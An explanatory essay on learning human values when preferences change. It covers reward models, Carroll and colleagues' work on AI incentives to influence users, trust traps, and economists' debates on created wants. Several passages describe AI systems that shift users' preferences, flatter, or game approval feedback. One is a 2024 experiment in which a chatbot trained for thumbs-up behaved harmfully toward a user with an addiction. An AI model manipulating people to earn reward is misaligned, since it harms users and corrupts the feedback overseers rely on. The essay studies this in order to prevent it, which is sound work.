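Companies update their assistants partly by training them on what people thought of earlier answers. If an assistant has influenced the people who judge it, the company trains the next version on opinions that the last one helped to form. How much this matters depends on what the training method assumes about people's preferences, and the usual methods of value learning assume that they stay the same while the machine learns and acts on them.

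### Three ways to learn a reward function

One method infers a person's reward function by finding the one that makes their choices most likely. It assumes that the function stays the same, even between choices made months apart. If the mother with the towels folded every one by hand in March because she enjoyed it, and none in June because she had grown sick of it, the system would conclude that she is indifferent to folding, although she wasn't indifferent in either month.

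Chatbot companies rely heavily on comparisons instead. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and engineers fit a reward model, r, whose scores predict the picks. The standard formula comes from a 1952 article by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. The formula fits this split if A's score is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than B's. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as 11.39 and 10. The company then uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

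The fixed target here is r, which scores the answer without accounting for the state of the person judging it. If people preferred answer A because it flattered them and they became less critical as they read, the gap would still be 1.39.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues proposed a third approach, the assistance game. A person and a machine act together, and the person's reward function determines the reward for both, but only the person knows that function. The machine starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it down by watching and asking. Because its best guess may be wrong, it often does better by checking first, or by letting the person switch it off, than by going ahead. For example, a robot designed this way would ask about the towels before acting on its guess.

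The standard assistance game still assumes that there is one true reward function to find. The mother's preferences are fixed but unknown to the robot, as a patient's blood type may be to a doctor. But asking her about towels might change her preferences, since people form some preferences when asked. A robot that could alter her preferences could also make its guess correct by changing them to match it.

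### A model in which preferences move

In 2024 Russell and four others at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out what happens without the fixed target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a machine that makes a series of decisions. It has one reward function. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has a whole family of them. Its parts are:

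- states, s, which describe the world outside the person
- preference states, θ, which describe whatever in the person affects how she evaluates things
- actions, a, that the AI can take, usually including doing nothing
- transitions, which give the probability of the next s and the next θ after each action
- reward functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each preference state, which score the AI's action and what follows from it

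The AI follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The AI's designers add up the scores over a number of steps called the horizon, H. The same action can now get different scores from different versions of the same person, so the designers have to decide which version's score to count.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" because it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They would rather not count a change of belief as a change in what someone wants, but existing methods for learning rewards cannot reliably separate the two. Their model therefore covers both a man who learns that cycling is safer than he thought and one who acquires a lasting taste for it. Even if engineers could separate out beliefs, they would still have to stop the AI from earning reward by deceiving people. One way might be to score its actions as a correctly informed person would.

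### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example has a man called Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. When the AI does nothing, he goes back to his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe an example in their appendix as mathematically identical, and its rewards supply the scores for doing nothing:

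| What the AI does | Score by Bob's original preferences | Score by his altered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Does nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the designers score each action by the preferences Bob has at that moment, which seems fair because he is the one living through it. At the first step Bob still has his original preferences, so showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100. At the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, so the same action scores +100, and it adds another 100 at each later step.

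| Horizon | Total if the AI always shows them | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

Over H steps, the total is 100(H − 2) if the AI converts Bob and 10H if it doesn't, so converting him gives the higher total when H is at least 3. The designers only asked the AI to please Bob at every step, but the best way to do that is to change him so that he is easier to please.

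Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it makes those preferences develop differently than they would under that baseline. The definition includes accidental side effects, so the AI doesn't have to intend to change the person.

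They also prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, and the AI can move her from one to the other but not back. If the long-run average score after the move is higher than the best average possible without it, the AI scores higher by influencing her, provided the horizon is long enough. Any loss from changing her occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

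### Can one add up the scores?

If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, −100 may be too small a penalty for the first step. If he gave it −1,000, influencing him would produce a higher total score only from the 13th step, and he could protect himself fully by making the penalty grow with the horizon. But the converted Bob could equally exaggerate how much he would hate to be changed back, and the original Bob would have to respond. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, and see no point at which the exaggeration would stop.

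Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues give another example in which this assumption alone makes influence score higher than leaving the person alone. Under a person's original preferences, doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0. Under her altered preferences, they score 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather the AI left her alone. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher only because both options score 20 points more under her altered preferences.

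The appendix example, which has the same numbers as Bob's case, makes it less attractive to always follow a person's original preferences. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the AI would be glad that it got Diana off the sofa, though others would call it paternalistic. If Bob's original preferences and Diana's altered ones are the right guides, no formula that uses only the numbers can treat both of them correctly.

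One objection is that the numbers leave out a good reason to treat Diana and Bob differently. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted help with her tired self, whereas Bob never asked for help in changing his politics. But people in the model score the AI's actions and cannot separately score being changed, so the model has no direct way to represent a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might settle such cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with hobbies, holidays and politics.

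### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which specifies whose evaluation counts. The last, ParetoUD, stands for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable".

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What earns a high score | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Pleasing her as she is then | Changing her pays if her new preferences give higher scores |
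| Final reward | The person's at the end | A good verdict in retrospect | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Doing what she first wanted, throughout | It can lock her in, or change her and make her miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as she would have become without the AI | Suiting that version of her | It can still reward influence, and gives no credit for helping her outgrow that version |
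| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Pleasing her while her preferences develop as they would have anyway | It forbids welcome changes too, and may leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Immediate approval | Quick influence still pays, and the AI cannot plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | Those of one preference state that the designers consider correct | Serving those preferences | Someone has to choose them, and serving them can push her away from them |
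| ParetoUD | Those of every preference state she could reach | Doing at least as well as inaction by all of them | Often only inaction qualifies |

Final reward has the worst result for Bob. Under this objective, the designers ask him at the end what he thinks. Even with a single step, the AI earns 100 points for converting him, because the converted Bob gives the verdict, and only 10 for leaving him alone. The objective is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but here the AI has chosen the wants that Bob judges by.

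The other six objectives leave Bob alone if he hasn't been converted, provided that designers using privileged reward pick his original preferences. Each of the six fails in some other example. Designers using privileged reward might pick the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, but nobody can observe those, so the choice remains a moral one.

The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, though they argue that current methods might learn similar numbers by asking people. One simple example is enough to show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The examples also make the designers' task easier than it would really be, because the designers know every version of the person, what each one wants and what would turn one into another. Real designers would have to estimate all of this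 from people's behaviour and answers, and would still face the same choice afterwards.

### Sticking to what people wanted first

Scoring an AI only by a person's initial preferences seems to remove its incentive to change what that person wants, because later preferences don't affect the score.

The first problem is lock-in, where the machine holds a person to the preferences she had at one moment. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers learn his reward function. The AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his original preferences and wants it to stop, the action that scores highest under the learned reward function is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences might encourage those patterns,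 even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Regularly asking Bob again what he wants may not solve the problem, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same each time.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can also reward it for pushing the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. He then rates every step −10, but his ratings don't affect the AI's score because only his initial preferences count.

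The AI has changed Derek's preferences because becoming a poet, as he wanted, also makes him dislike being one. Natural shifts reward has the same problem. Without the AI, Derek would still have wanted to be a poet, so this objective counts that ambition and leads the AI to push him toward it too. Parents sometimes do this to their children with music lessons, but they can notice when the child is miserable and change their minds.

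An AI can do all this without saying anything. Carroll and colleagues describe how this might happen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that AI researchers use for experiments. In their version, the player comes to like whichever task she does. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much she likes handling onions, and 1 − θ represents how much she likes handling plates. Each time she delivers an onion, θ moves halfway to 1, so a player who starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two. Every soup needs three onions but only one plate, so an onion lover can enjoy the game more than a plate lover.

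A robot that maximises real-time reward could stand in front of the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. A robot scored by her initial taste for plates instead has an incentive to block the onions so that she never discovers she likes them. Both scenarios were reasoned through rather than tested in experiments. They are closer to the household robot than Bob's case is, because a family can come to like daily fresh sheets without anyone recommending them.

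### Shorter horizons

Designers might prevent some influence by stopping the AI from planning ahead. Bob, for example, is safe if the horizon is one or two steps. A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer to carry out, and it can remove the incentive for other influence. But it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses readers' trust later, and a recommender system with a one-step horizon is optimized only for the click. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

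Scoring a system over a longer horizon counts later harms, but it also lets the system learn slower ways to influence people, such as building a compulsive habit. Lengthening the horizon to reduce clickbait might therefore encourage addiction.

The best horizon can be hard to find even for a single kind of influence. In one of the appendix examples, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence costs 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, and eventually negative amounts. Adding these up gives the following:

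| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 | Doing nothing |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 | Doing nothing |

A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would create an influence incentive, and cutting it further to 5 would remove that incentive. The designer couldn't tell this without already knowing these numbers.

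A system may also plan further ahead than its designers think. Around 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session would last. That length depends on what the viewer watches next, and so on what the system will recommend next. Each time engineers retrain such a system on data from its latest recommendations, it gets better at choosing videos that start long sessions. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same recommendations as deliberate long-term planning, even though the system chooses only one video at a time. They add that real predictions are often poor and that viewers' circumstances keep changing, which may weaken the effect.

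### When doing nothing is the only safe choice

ParetoUD allows an AI to change a person, but only through policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, the AI follows one for which no alternative is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the others.

This objective works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The objective therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor either way, but doesn't determine which career it should choose.

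It takes no action for either Bob or Diana. The original Bob rates any exposure to conspiracy theories as worse than inaction, which rules it out. The tired Diana likewise vetoes the trainer's nudges, even though the energetic Diana would be grateful for them. Under the same rule, a pupil who hates geometry could veto a good teacher.

Which selves have a veto also depends on the AI. A more persuasive system can lead a person to more preference states, including some that nobody would want her to reach, and her possible self in each state has to approve everything the AI does. A very persuasive assistant might therefore have to refuse harmless requests because of objections from selves its user will never become. Carroll and colleagues suggest that, where nothing passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This is reasonable for a machine that spreads conspiracy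 theories, but less so for an AI personal trainer.

ParetoUD, natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward all compare the AI's actions with doing nothing, but it is often unclear what doing nothing means. A recommender system, for example, has to put something at the top of the page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks items by readers' votes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen a random selection or the most recent items instead, the same system could have counted as having more or less influence.

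Technology shapes the baseline too. Without the bed-making robot, the family's wants would still have been influenced by its washing machine, its phones and advertisements for other robots. Comparing the family with that baseline could show how the robot changed their wants, but not whether weekly sheets were a better standard than daily ones, because an earlier machine helped to produce the weekly standard.

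### How closely does this match real training?

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to the model. Their reward is usually clicks or viewing time, and people click and watch according to what they want at the time, so the systems roughly maximise real-time reward.

Chatbots trained on comparisons are harder to classify. If each word of an answer counts as a step, the method resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading all of it, when it may already have swayed them. If each answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. Either way, training can reward flattery, and researchers have found that chatbots trained this way do tend to flatter. But we would also expect them to flatter if people simply like praise and their preferences haven't changed.

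The comparison depends on Carroll and colleagues' idealised assumptions. The system must be able to infer a person's preference state from what it observes, people in the same state must change in the same ways, and the training must cover the kinds of people who will use the system. In practice, comparisons often come from paid raters who judge other people's conversations. Training on their judgements creates an incentive to sway the rater, which may or may not involve swaying the user. The resulting reward model also mixes the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues liken it to a privileged reward that belongs to no actual person, and they see no reason to expect such a haphazard mixture to balance people's preferences correctly.

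Simulations gave some early evidence that systems can learn these strategies through training. In 2022 Carroll and three colleagues trained recommender systems on simulated users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. Systems trained to maximise long-term engagement learned to shift those preferences in ways that increased engagement. The researchers also estimated how the preferences would otherwise have developed and penalised systems for departures from that estimate. With this penalty, the systems influenced users less and still kept them engaged. Because the simulated users followed rules that the researchers had chosen, the work could not show that real users' preferences are as easy to shift. Two years later Carroll and his co-authors still considered it an open question whether real recommender systems discover harmful long-term strategies.

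Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tried something similar with chatbots in 2024. They took a model that already had safety training and trained it further to get a thumbs up from simulated users (Carroll 2024, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*). Approval rose, but the chatbot very occasionally behaved harmfully, for instance with a user whose stored notes mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. Because most users got ordinary answers, a company that read a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

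This experiment is about feedback more than changed wants, since a chatbot can win approval from someone with an addiction by indulging a desire he already has. Sharma and colleagues later found that real users tended to approve of conversations in which they handed moral judgements to Claude. This makes the worry about feedback less hypothetical, but it doesn't show that a company's training has amplified the pattern.

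### Assistants that remember who their users were

More recent work has turned to personal assistants that keep a record of their user and update it. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three researchers at Google DeepMind model a population in which everyone has one. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, two rules describe each pair. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would suit current social conditions:

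Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + λ(Vₜ − Mₜ)

Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + α(Mₜ − Vₜ) + w(Eₜ − Vₜ)

The first rule moves the record towards the user's present values at speed λ. Under the second, experience pulls the user towards what suits the times, with strength w, while the assistant pulls her back towards its record of what she used to value, with strength α. The assistant has this pull because she relies on the assistant, which keeps acting on that record.

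If conditions drift steadily by an amount v at each step, these rules imply that the user eventually follows them at a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

When w = 0.1, a user without an assistant (α = 0) is ten steps behind the times. With an assistant (α = 0.1) that updates its record slowly (λ = 0.05), she is 30 steps behind. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, she is 12 steps behind. These numbers are only illustrations, but an assistant could hold someone back in this way by faithfully serving wants she used to have.

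A user may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, even if those values don't suit their circumstances. If a user's values and the assistant's record both fall behind her circumstances, they will still match each other, which the researchers call a trust trap. They conclude from equations and simulations that an assistant whose influence stays fixed risks locking people in, and that a more adaptive one may be preferable.

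The conclusion depends on having a target, E, for values to catch up with. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical claims, and they accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. But their model treats someone who resists a cruel new norm as merely lagging behind E. They also assume how strongly assistants influence people instead of measuring it, so the model can show what would follow from a strong influence but not whether assistants have one.

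The assistant in this model only pulls people towards their own past, whereas Bob's AI pulls him towards whatever scores best. The two dangers call for different precautions. Updating the record quickly protects a user whose values have changed for good reasons, but with Bob, the AI would soon record his new beliefs as his values and start serving those.

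## Does the circle make it impossible to specify what we want?

A record that fits Bob only because the assistant changed him is no evidence that the change was good for him. A sceptic can extend this point into a general argument about technology:

1. People choose technology by their present wants.
2. Earlier technology produced those wants.
3. Wants that a process produced cannot justify that process.
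4. So people's wants cannot justify any choice of technology.

If the argument works, the family could still give its robot exact instructions about the sheets, and the robot could follow them. But the family's wants would not be a reason to think the robot was worth having.

### The dependence effect

The third premise resembles a claim about consumer goods that the economist John Kenneth Galbraith made in *The Affluent Society* (1958). Galbraith was attacking the belief that a rich country urgently needs to produce more private goods. He complained that other economists treated people's wants as given and saw their task as finding ways to satisfy them.

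Galbraith did not generally mind where wants came from, but he objected to praising production for satisfying wants it creates. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware each morning, he wrote, there would be every reason to help the man find those goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith compared people who praise production in this way to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

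He argued that production creates the wants it satisfies, both because people want what they see their neighbours have and because companies advertise. He called this the "dependence effect". In a later edition he put American spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he acknowledged that not all of it went on creating wants. His formal conclusion was only that economists can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher, because their welfare "may be the same".

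Galbraith also made the bolder but doubtful claim that wants which advertisers can create are not very urgent, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he needs food. People with high blood pressure usually feel nothing, and somebody does need to tell them that they need treatment. One of Galbraith's own comparisons also counts against him. He imagined a man who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians need beds as urgently as anyone, but it would be a mistake to count their treatment as a service the doctor had done the town. A want can therefore be urgent without being an argument in favour of whoever created it.

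### Hayek and the taste for Jane Austen

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people would not want most things if nobody produced them. He thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Few people think less of poetry because schools deliberately teach pupils to like it.

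Hayek also objected to the suggestion that producers determine what people want. He argued that each producer tries to, but competes with all the others and with the example set by the buyer's neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately decide what consumers will want.

Galbraith accepted that there can be an admirable case for satisfying wants with bizarre or even immoral origins, as Econlib, a website about economics, points out. He objected to praising a process for satisfying wants that it had created. Thomas DiLorenzo, who edited the collection *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), calls the reply a "complete demolition", but he misreads Galbraith as valuing only innate needs.

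Hayek's example does bear on this narrower complaint, because publishing novels creates much of the demand for novels. It shows that something can be worth producing even if producing it creates the want for it. But readers can defend novels by saying more than that they want them. They can say that novels help them understand other people, which they would care about anyway. A smoker who can say only that cigarettes satisfy his craving has a much weaker defence, even though what he says is true.

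Galbraith is therefore right that satisfying a created want does not prove that people are better off, though Hayek is right that they may be. Whether they are depends partly on whether the satisfaction relieves a discomfort that came with the want or adds a pleasure. Daily fresh sheets mostly spare the family a discomfort it did not feel before the robot arrived, so it may be no better off than it was with weekly ones. A woman who discovers Austen was not suffering before, so the pleasure she gets from the novels is a gain.

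Hayek's claim about competing producers is factual, and it was reasonable for the shops and advertisements of 1961. It is weaker for someone who gets most of her advice from a single AI assistant, because her situation is closer to the one in which he conceded that Galbraith might be right. But in experiments, assistants have had modest or short-lived effects, and none of these experiments shows that an assistant can determine what people will want.

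### Where a want came from, and what it can justify

Even if all three premises were true, the sceptical argument would have a gap. Under premise 3, a want can't justify the process that produced it. Under premise 2, that process is earlier technology, but the family is choosing later technology. Its wish for clean sheets every week came from its washing machine, so the wish can't justify the washing machine. But the robot had no part in producing the wish, so the family can use the wish to judge the robot.

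To close the gap, the sceptic has to treat all technology, past and future, as one process. People's wants would then be unable to justify having technology at all. They might still justify choosing one machine over another, as long as they did not favour a machine simply because it had shaped them.

Premise 3 is also too strong. A child who learns by drilling that seven eights are 56 still has a true belief, and the cause of a want does not automatically discredit it either. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares people's choices to votes. A ballot counts regardless of what made the voter choose that candidate, and he argues that a free society should protect people's other choices in the same way. This is a good reason to let people decide for themselves, but it does not show that their wants are a good guide, just as winning an election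 does not show that the winner was the best candidate.

The origin of a want does matter when it makes people's approval uninformative. Von Weizsäcker, an economist who has worked on changing tastes for decades, compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length changes with the table's. If families come to approve of whichever bed-making schedule their robot arrived with, their approval cannot show which schedule is better. The third premise would be more defensible if it said that approval is no evidence for a process that would have produced that approval whether its results were good or bad. This version casts doubt on the family's opinion of its bed-making schedule, but not on the parents' opinion that the robot must not scald the baby, because no factory setting would lead them to approve of scalding.

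The second premise exaggerates too. Technology influences most wants, but it did not produce the desire to eat, rest or avoid pain. These biological wants rule out many things a machine might do, but they settle few of the remaining choices. For example, a family's need to eat does not determine whether the robot should cook.

Other wants are acquired but older than the technology in question. People wanted news of absent relatives before there were telephones, so they could use that want to judge telephones, even though letters and postal services had shaped it. A want only has to be independent of the thing that people are judging, and such wants are much easier to find than wants that no technology has ever shaped.

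### Rebuilding the boat at sea

A sceptic may answer that this only moves the problem back, since we can still ask where the older want came from and what justifies *it*. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath addressed a similar worry about knowledge by comparing people to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it in dry dock. They can replace any beam, and in time perhaps every beam, but only while the rest of the ship keeps them afloat.

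People can revise their wants in this way. The parents might notice that daily washing is pushing up the water bill, and that they would rather spend the money on a holiday. Their wish for a holiday then gives them a reason to question their taste for fresh sheets. Next year, they might question the holiday because of what flying does to the climate. Each time, they rely on wants they are not questioning, but no want is permanently exempt. Premise 3 seems to require a dry dock, a want with no history that could support all the others. People don't have a dry dock for their beliefs either, and they still correct mistakes in them.

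Neurath's boat shows that people can improve their wants without a fixed foundation, but not that people with different starting points would come to agree. Two crews who start with different ships may both replace beams sensibly for years and end up with different but sound ships.

### A small model of the loop

A little arithmetic shows when they would. The model is a teaching device, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose a town has to decide how many of its buses should run without drivers. Let w be the share of residents who want driverless buses, and a the share of buses that the town has automated. Let b be an anchor that does not depend on technology, which is the share who would want driverless buses if only needs and values of that kind counted, such as the wish to get home safely at night. The weight of the anchor, m, lies between 0 and 1. In the next period, the share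 who want driverless buses is

w′ = m·b + (1 − m)·a

The larger m is, the less the buses that people already ride affect what they want.

Suppose first that the town automates as many buses as people want, so that a = w. With m = 0.3 and b = 0.5, a town that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.78, then 0.70, then 0.64, and keeps moving towards 0.5. Its distance from the anchor shrinks by 30% each time. For any m above 0, the town approaches b wherever it starts. If m = 0, the formula becomes w′ = w, and the town stays wherever it starts, whether at 0.9 or 0.1. This is the case the sceptic describes, and it arises only if nothing but the current buses affects what people want.

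The return to the anchor can be very slow. With m = 0.05, halving the distance takes 14 periods, or 70 years if the town reconsiders its buses every five years. Day (1986) says in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing* that economists could safely leave the effects of experience on wants to psychologists if the adjustment were fast enough and long-run demand were well behaved. An adjustment that takes 70 years to get halfway is too slow for anyone who has to decide about buses now.

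Now suppose that the town votes, and automates all its buses if w is above 0.5 and none otherwise. With m = 0.3 and b = 0.5, a town that starts at 0.6 automates everything. Support rises to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85 and stays there. A town that starts at 0.4 keeps its drivers, and support falls to 0.15. The two towns had similar opinions and the same anchor, but they end up far apart. Changing the anchor and its weight gives these results:

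| Weight of the anchor (m) | Anchor (b) | A start of 0.6 settles at | A start of 0.4 settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In the last row the first town automates its buses, but support drops to 0.44. It then votes to bring the drivers back, and support settles at 0.24, as in the other town. For the towns to end up agreeing like this, the anchor must favour one side and have enough weight. In the third row it has the same weight as in the last, but it lies exactly at the threshold and so favours neither side. In the second row it favours one side but has too little weight. When b is 0.3, the starting point stops mattering once m is above about 0.71.

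Measuring m would be hard. The phone users who were paid to cut their screen time drifted back towards their old habits when the payments stopped. They may have been returning to an anchor, or technology may have drawn them back, since they still had the same apps and their friends were still using them.

### Can a series of improvements lead nowhere?

The model represents wants as a single number. Von Weizsäcker studied people who choose among many goods and asked whether anything can count as progress if tastes change along the way. In *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971), he gave a first answer for a world with only two goods. He later extended the result to more goods. By his own account in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), many theorists had believed that it would not extend, and none had followed it up.

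His method avoids asking whether a person is happier with her new tastes than with her old ones. He looks instead at a series of changes, each of which she prefers to staying as she is, judging by the tastes she has at that moment. The danger is that such a series could go round in a circle. His example uses three unnamed options, which could be homes:

| Where she lives now | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
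|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | House | Flat | Farm |
| House | Farm | House | Flat |
| Farm | Flat | Farm | House |

She moves from the flat to the house, then to the farm, then back to the flat. Each move is an improvement by her tastes at the time, but she has paid for three moves and is back where she started. She is caught in the kind of circle Galbraith compared to a squirrel wheel, even though no advertising changed her tastes.

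To rule this out, von Weizsäcker mainly assumes that having something never turns people against it. If a woman in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she must still prefer Paris once she has moved there. He calls such tastes adaptive, though philosophers usually use that word for the tastes of people who stop wanting what they cannot have. The woman with the three homes meets this condition, so it is not enough on its own. He also assumes, most importantly, that more of everything is always better and that small changes in goods or tastes do not overturn a ranking. With these further assumptions, he proves that improvements cannot go in a circle.

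This answers part of the sceptical argument, because a series of choices can have a direction even when each choice follows wants that earlier choices shaped. How much it answers depends on whether people's tastes meet his condition. Studies of consumer demand do find that people who bought more of something in the past tend to want more of it now, as the condition implies. His other evidence is weaker. He describes the success of Western society over several centuries as "proof", in his own quotation marks, but economies could have grown whether or not people's tastes met the condition. People who tire of whatever they have would not meet it, and someone could lead them through a series of choices that ends where it started.

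Even when improvements have a direction, they may not all lead to the same place. In the 2013 paper, von Weizsäcker describes a person with a fixed income who could settle into either of two patterns of spending. Once she has settled into one, she prefers it to any small change. A "watershed" lies between the two patterns, and the side she starts on determines where she ends up.

He does offer a way to compare the two patterns. The second is better if a series of steps, each an improvement at the time, leads from the first to the second and no such series leads back. But she may never take those steps, because she can't afford the early ones or doesn't know about them. He suspects that countries get stuck in the same way. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own system for financing health care, and he guesses that two of the three would be better off with another. He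 gives no evidence for this guess, and it would be hard to find any by asking people in the three countries.

Von Weizsäcker applies the same idea to advertising. He would object to an advertisement that pushed someone over the watershed to the worse of the two patterns and kept her there. Cigarette advertising might do this, because a smoker may lack the willpower to return to the better pattern. Von Weizsäcker does not object to an advertisement merely because it changes someone's tastes, since new products do that too.

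### When the starting point decides

Household loops are often mild. The family can change its robot's bed-making schedule on any day, so it has many chances to correct the schedule to suit wants that have nothing to do with the robot, such as sleeping late on Saturdays. This resembles the case in which a = w. The correction may be slow, and a family that never looks at the setting may never make it.

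The starting point matters more when the choice is all or nothing, and when the wants that the technology has not shaped are weak or evenly divided. In the first row of the table, a survey would find 85% support for driverless buses in one town and 15% in the other. Residents of both towns could be well informed, and asking them more carefully would not make their answers agree. Von Weizsäcker's comparison would not help either, because a town that must automate all its buses or none has no small steps to try.

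Whoever can set the starting point then has a lot of power. Suppose a company lends driverless buses for one period to the town where support began at 0.4. With m = 0.3 and b = 0.5, support rises to 0.85, and the town votes to keep them. The company can truthfully report that residents who have tried the buses overwhelmingly want them. In the town with m = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the same trial raises support only to 0.44, and the town returns the buses. If it had already dismissed its drivers and could not hire new ones, it would be stuck with buses that most people did not want. That would harm the residents, but they could still see that they had made a mistake.

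Residents of the two towns that disagree can still specify most of what they want from their buses. In both towns, they want buses that stop for pedestrians, arrive on time and cost little, and they would want this whichever way the first vote had gone. Only their answer about drivers depends on the result of that vote.

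## Which of a person's changing wants should count?

A person whose wants have changed may disagree with her earlier self as firmly as two towns that have come to want different buses disagree with each other. Each town can run its own buses, but she has only one life in which to act on her earlier or later wants.

Joan, a hypothetical retired teacher, used to write to her sister every other Sunday. She thought the effort was the point of a letter, and would have been embarrassed to send one that somebody else had written. Then she asked an AI assistant for help with a difficult letter of condolence, and was pleased with the result. Two years later, the assistant writes all her letters from a few bits of news she gives it, and she reads each draft before sending it. She keeps in touch with more people than she used to, finds writing letters herself tedious, and is content.

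Joan's sister is about to turn 70, and Joan asks the assistant for a birthday letter. It could write the letter, or it could first encourage her to write this one herself.

### What she wants now

If we go by Joan's present wants, the assistant should write the letter. The best argument for going by them is that she is the one who has to live with the result. Anyone who overrules her has to replace her judgement with someone else's or with that of her former self.

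The main objection is that the assistant helped to produce the want it is now satisfying. Present wants are also a poor guide when acting on them will change them. Pettigrew (2021) gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. Someone who has been working all morning would like five minutes on social media, but would rather stay off it than spend half an hour there. Once he has logged on, he most wants the half hour, and when it is over he returns to his first ranking. If he follows his wants at each moment, he gets the outcome that he ranks last both before and after.

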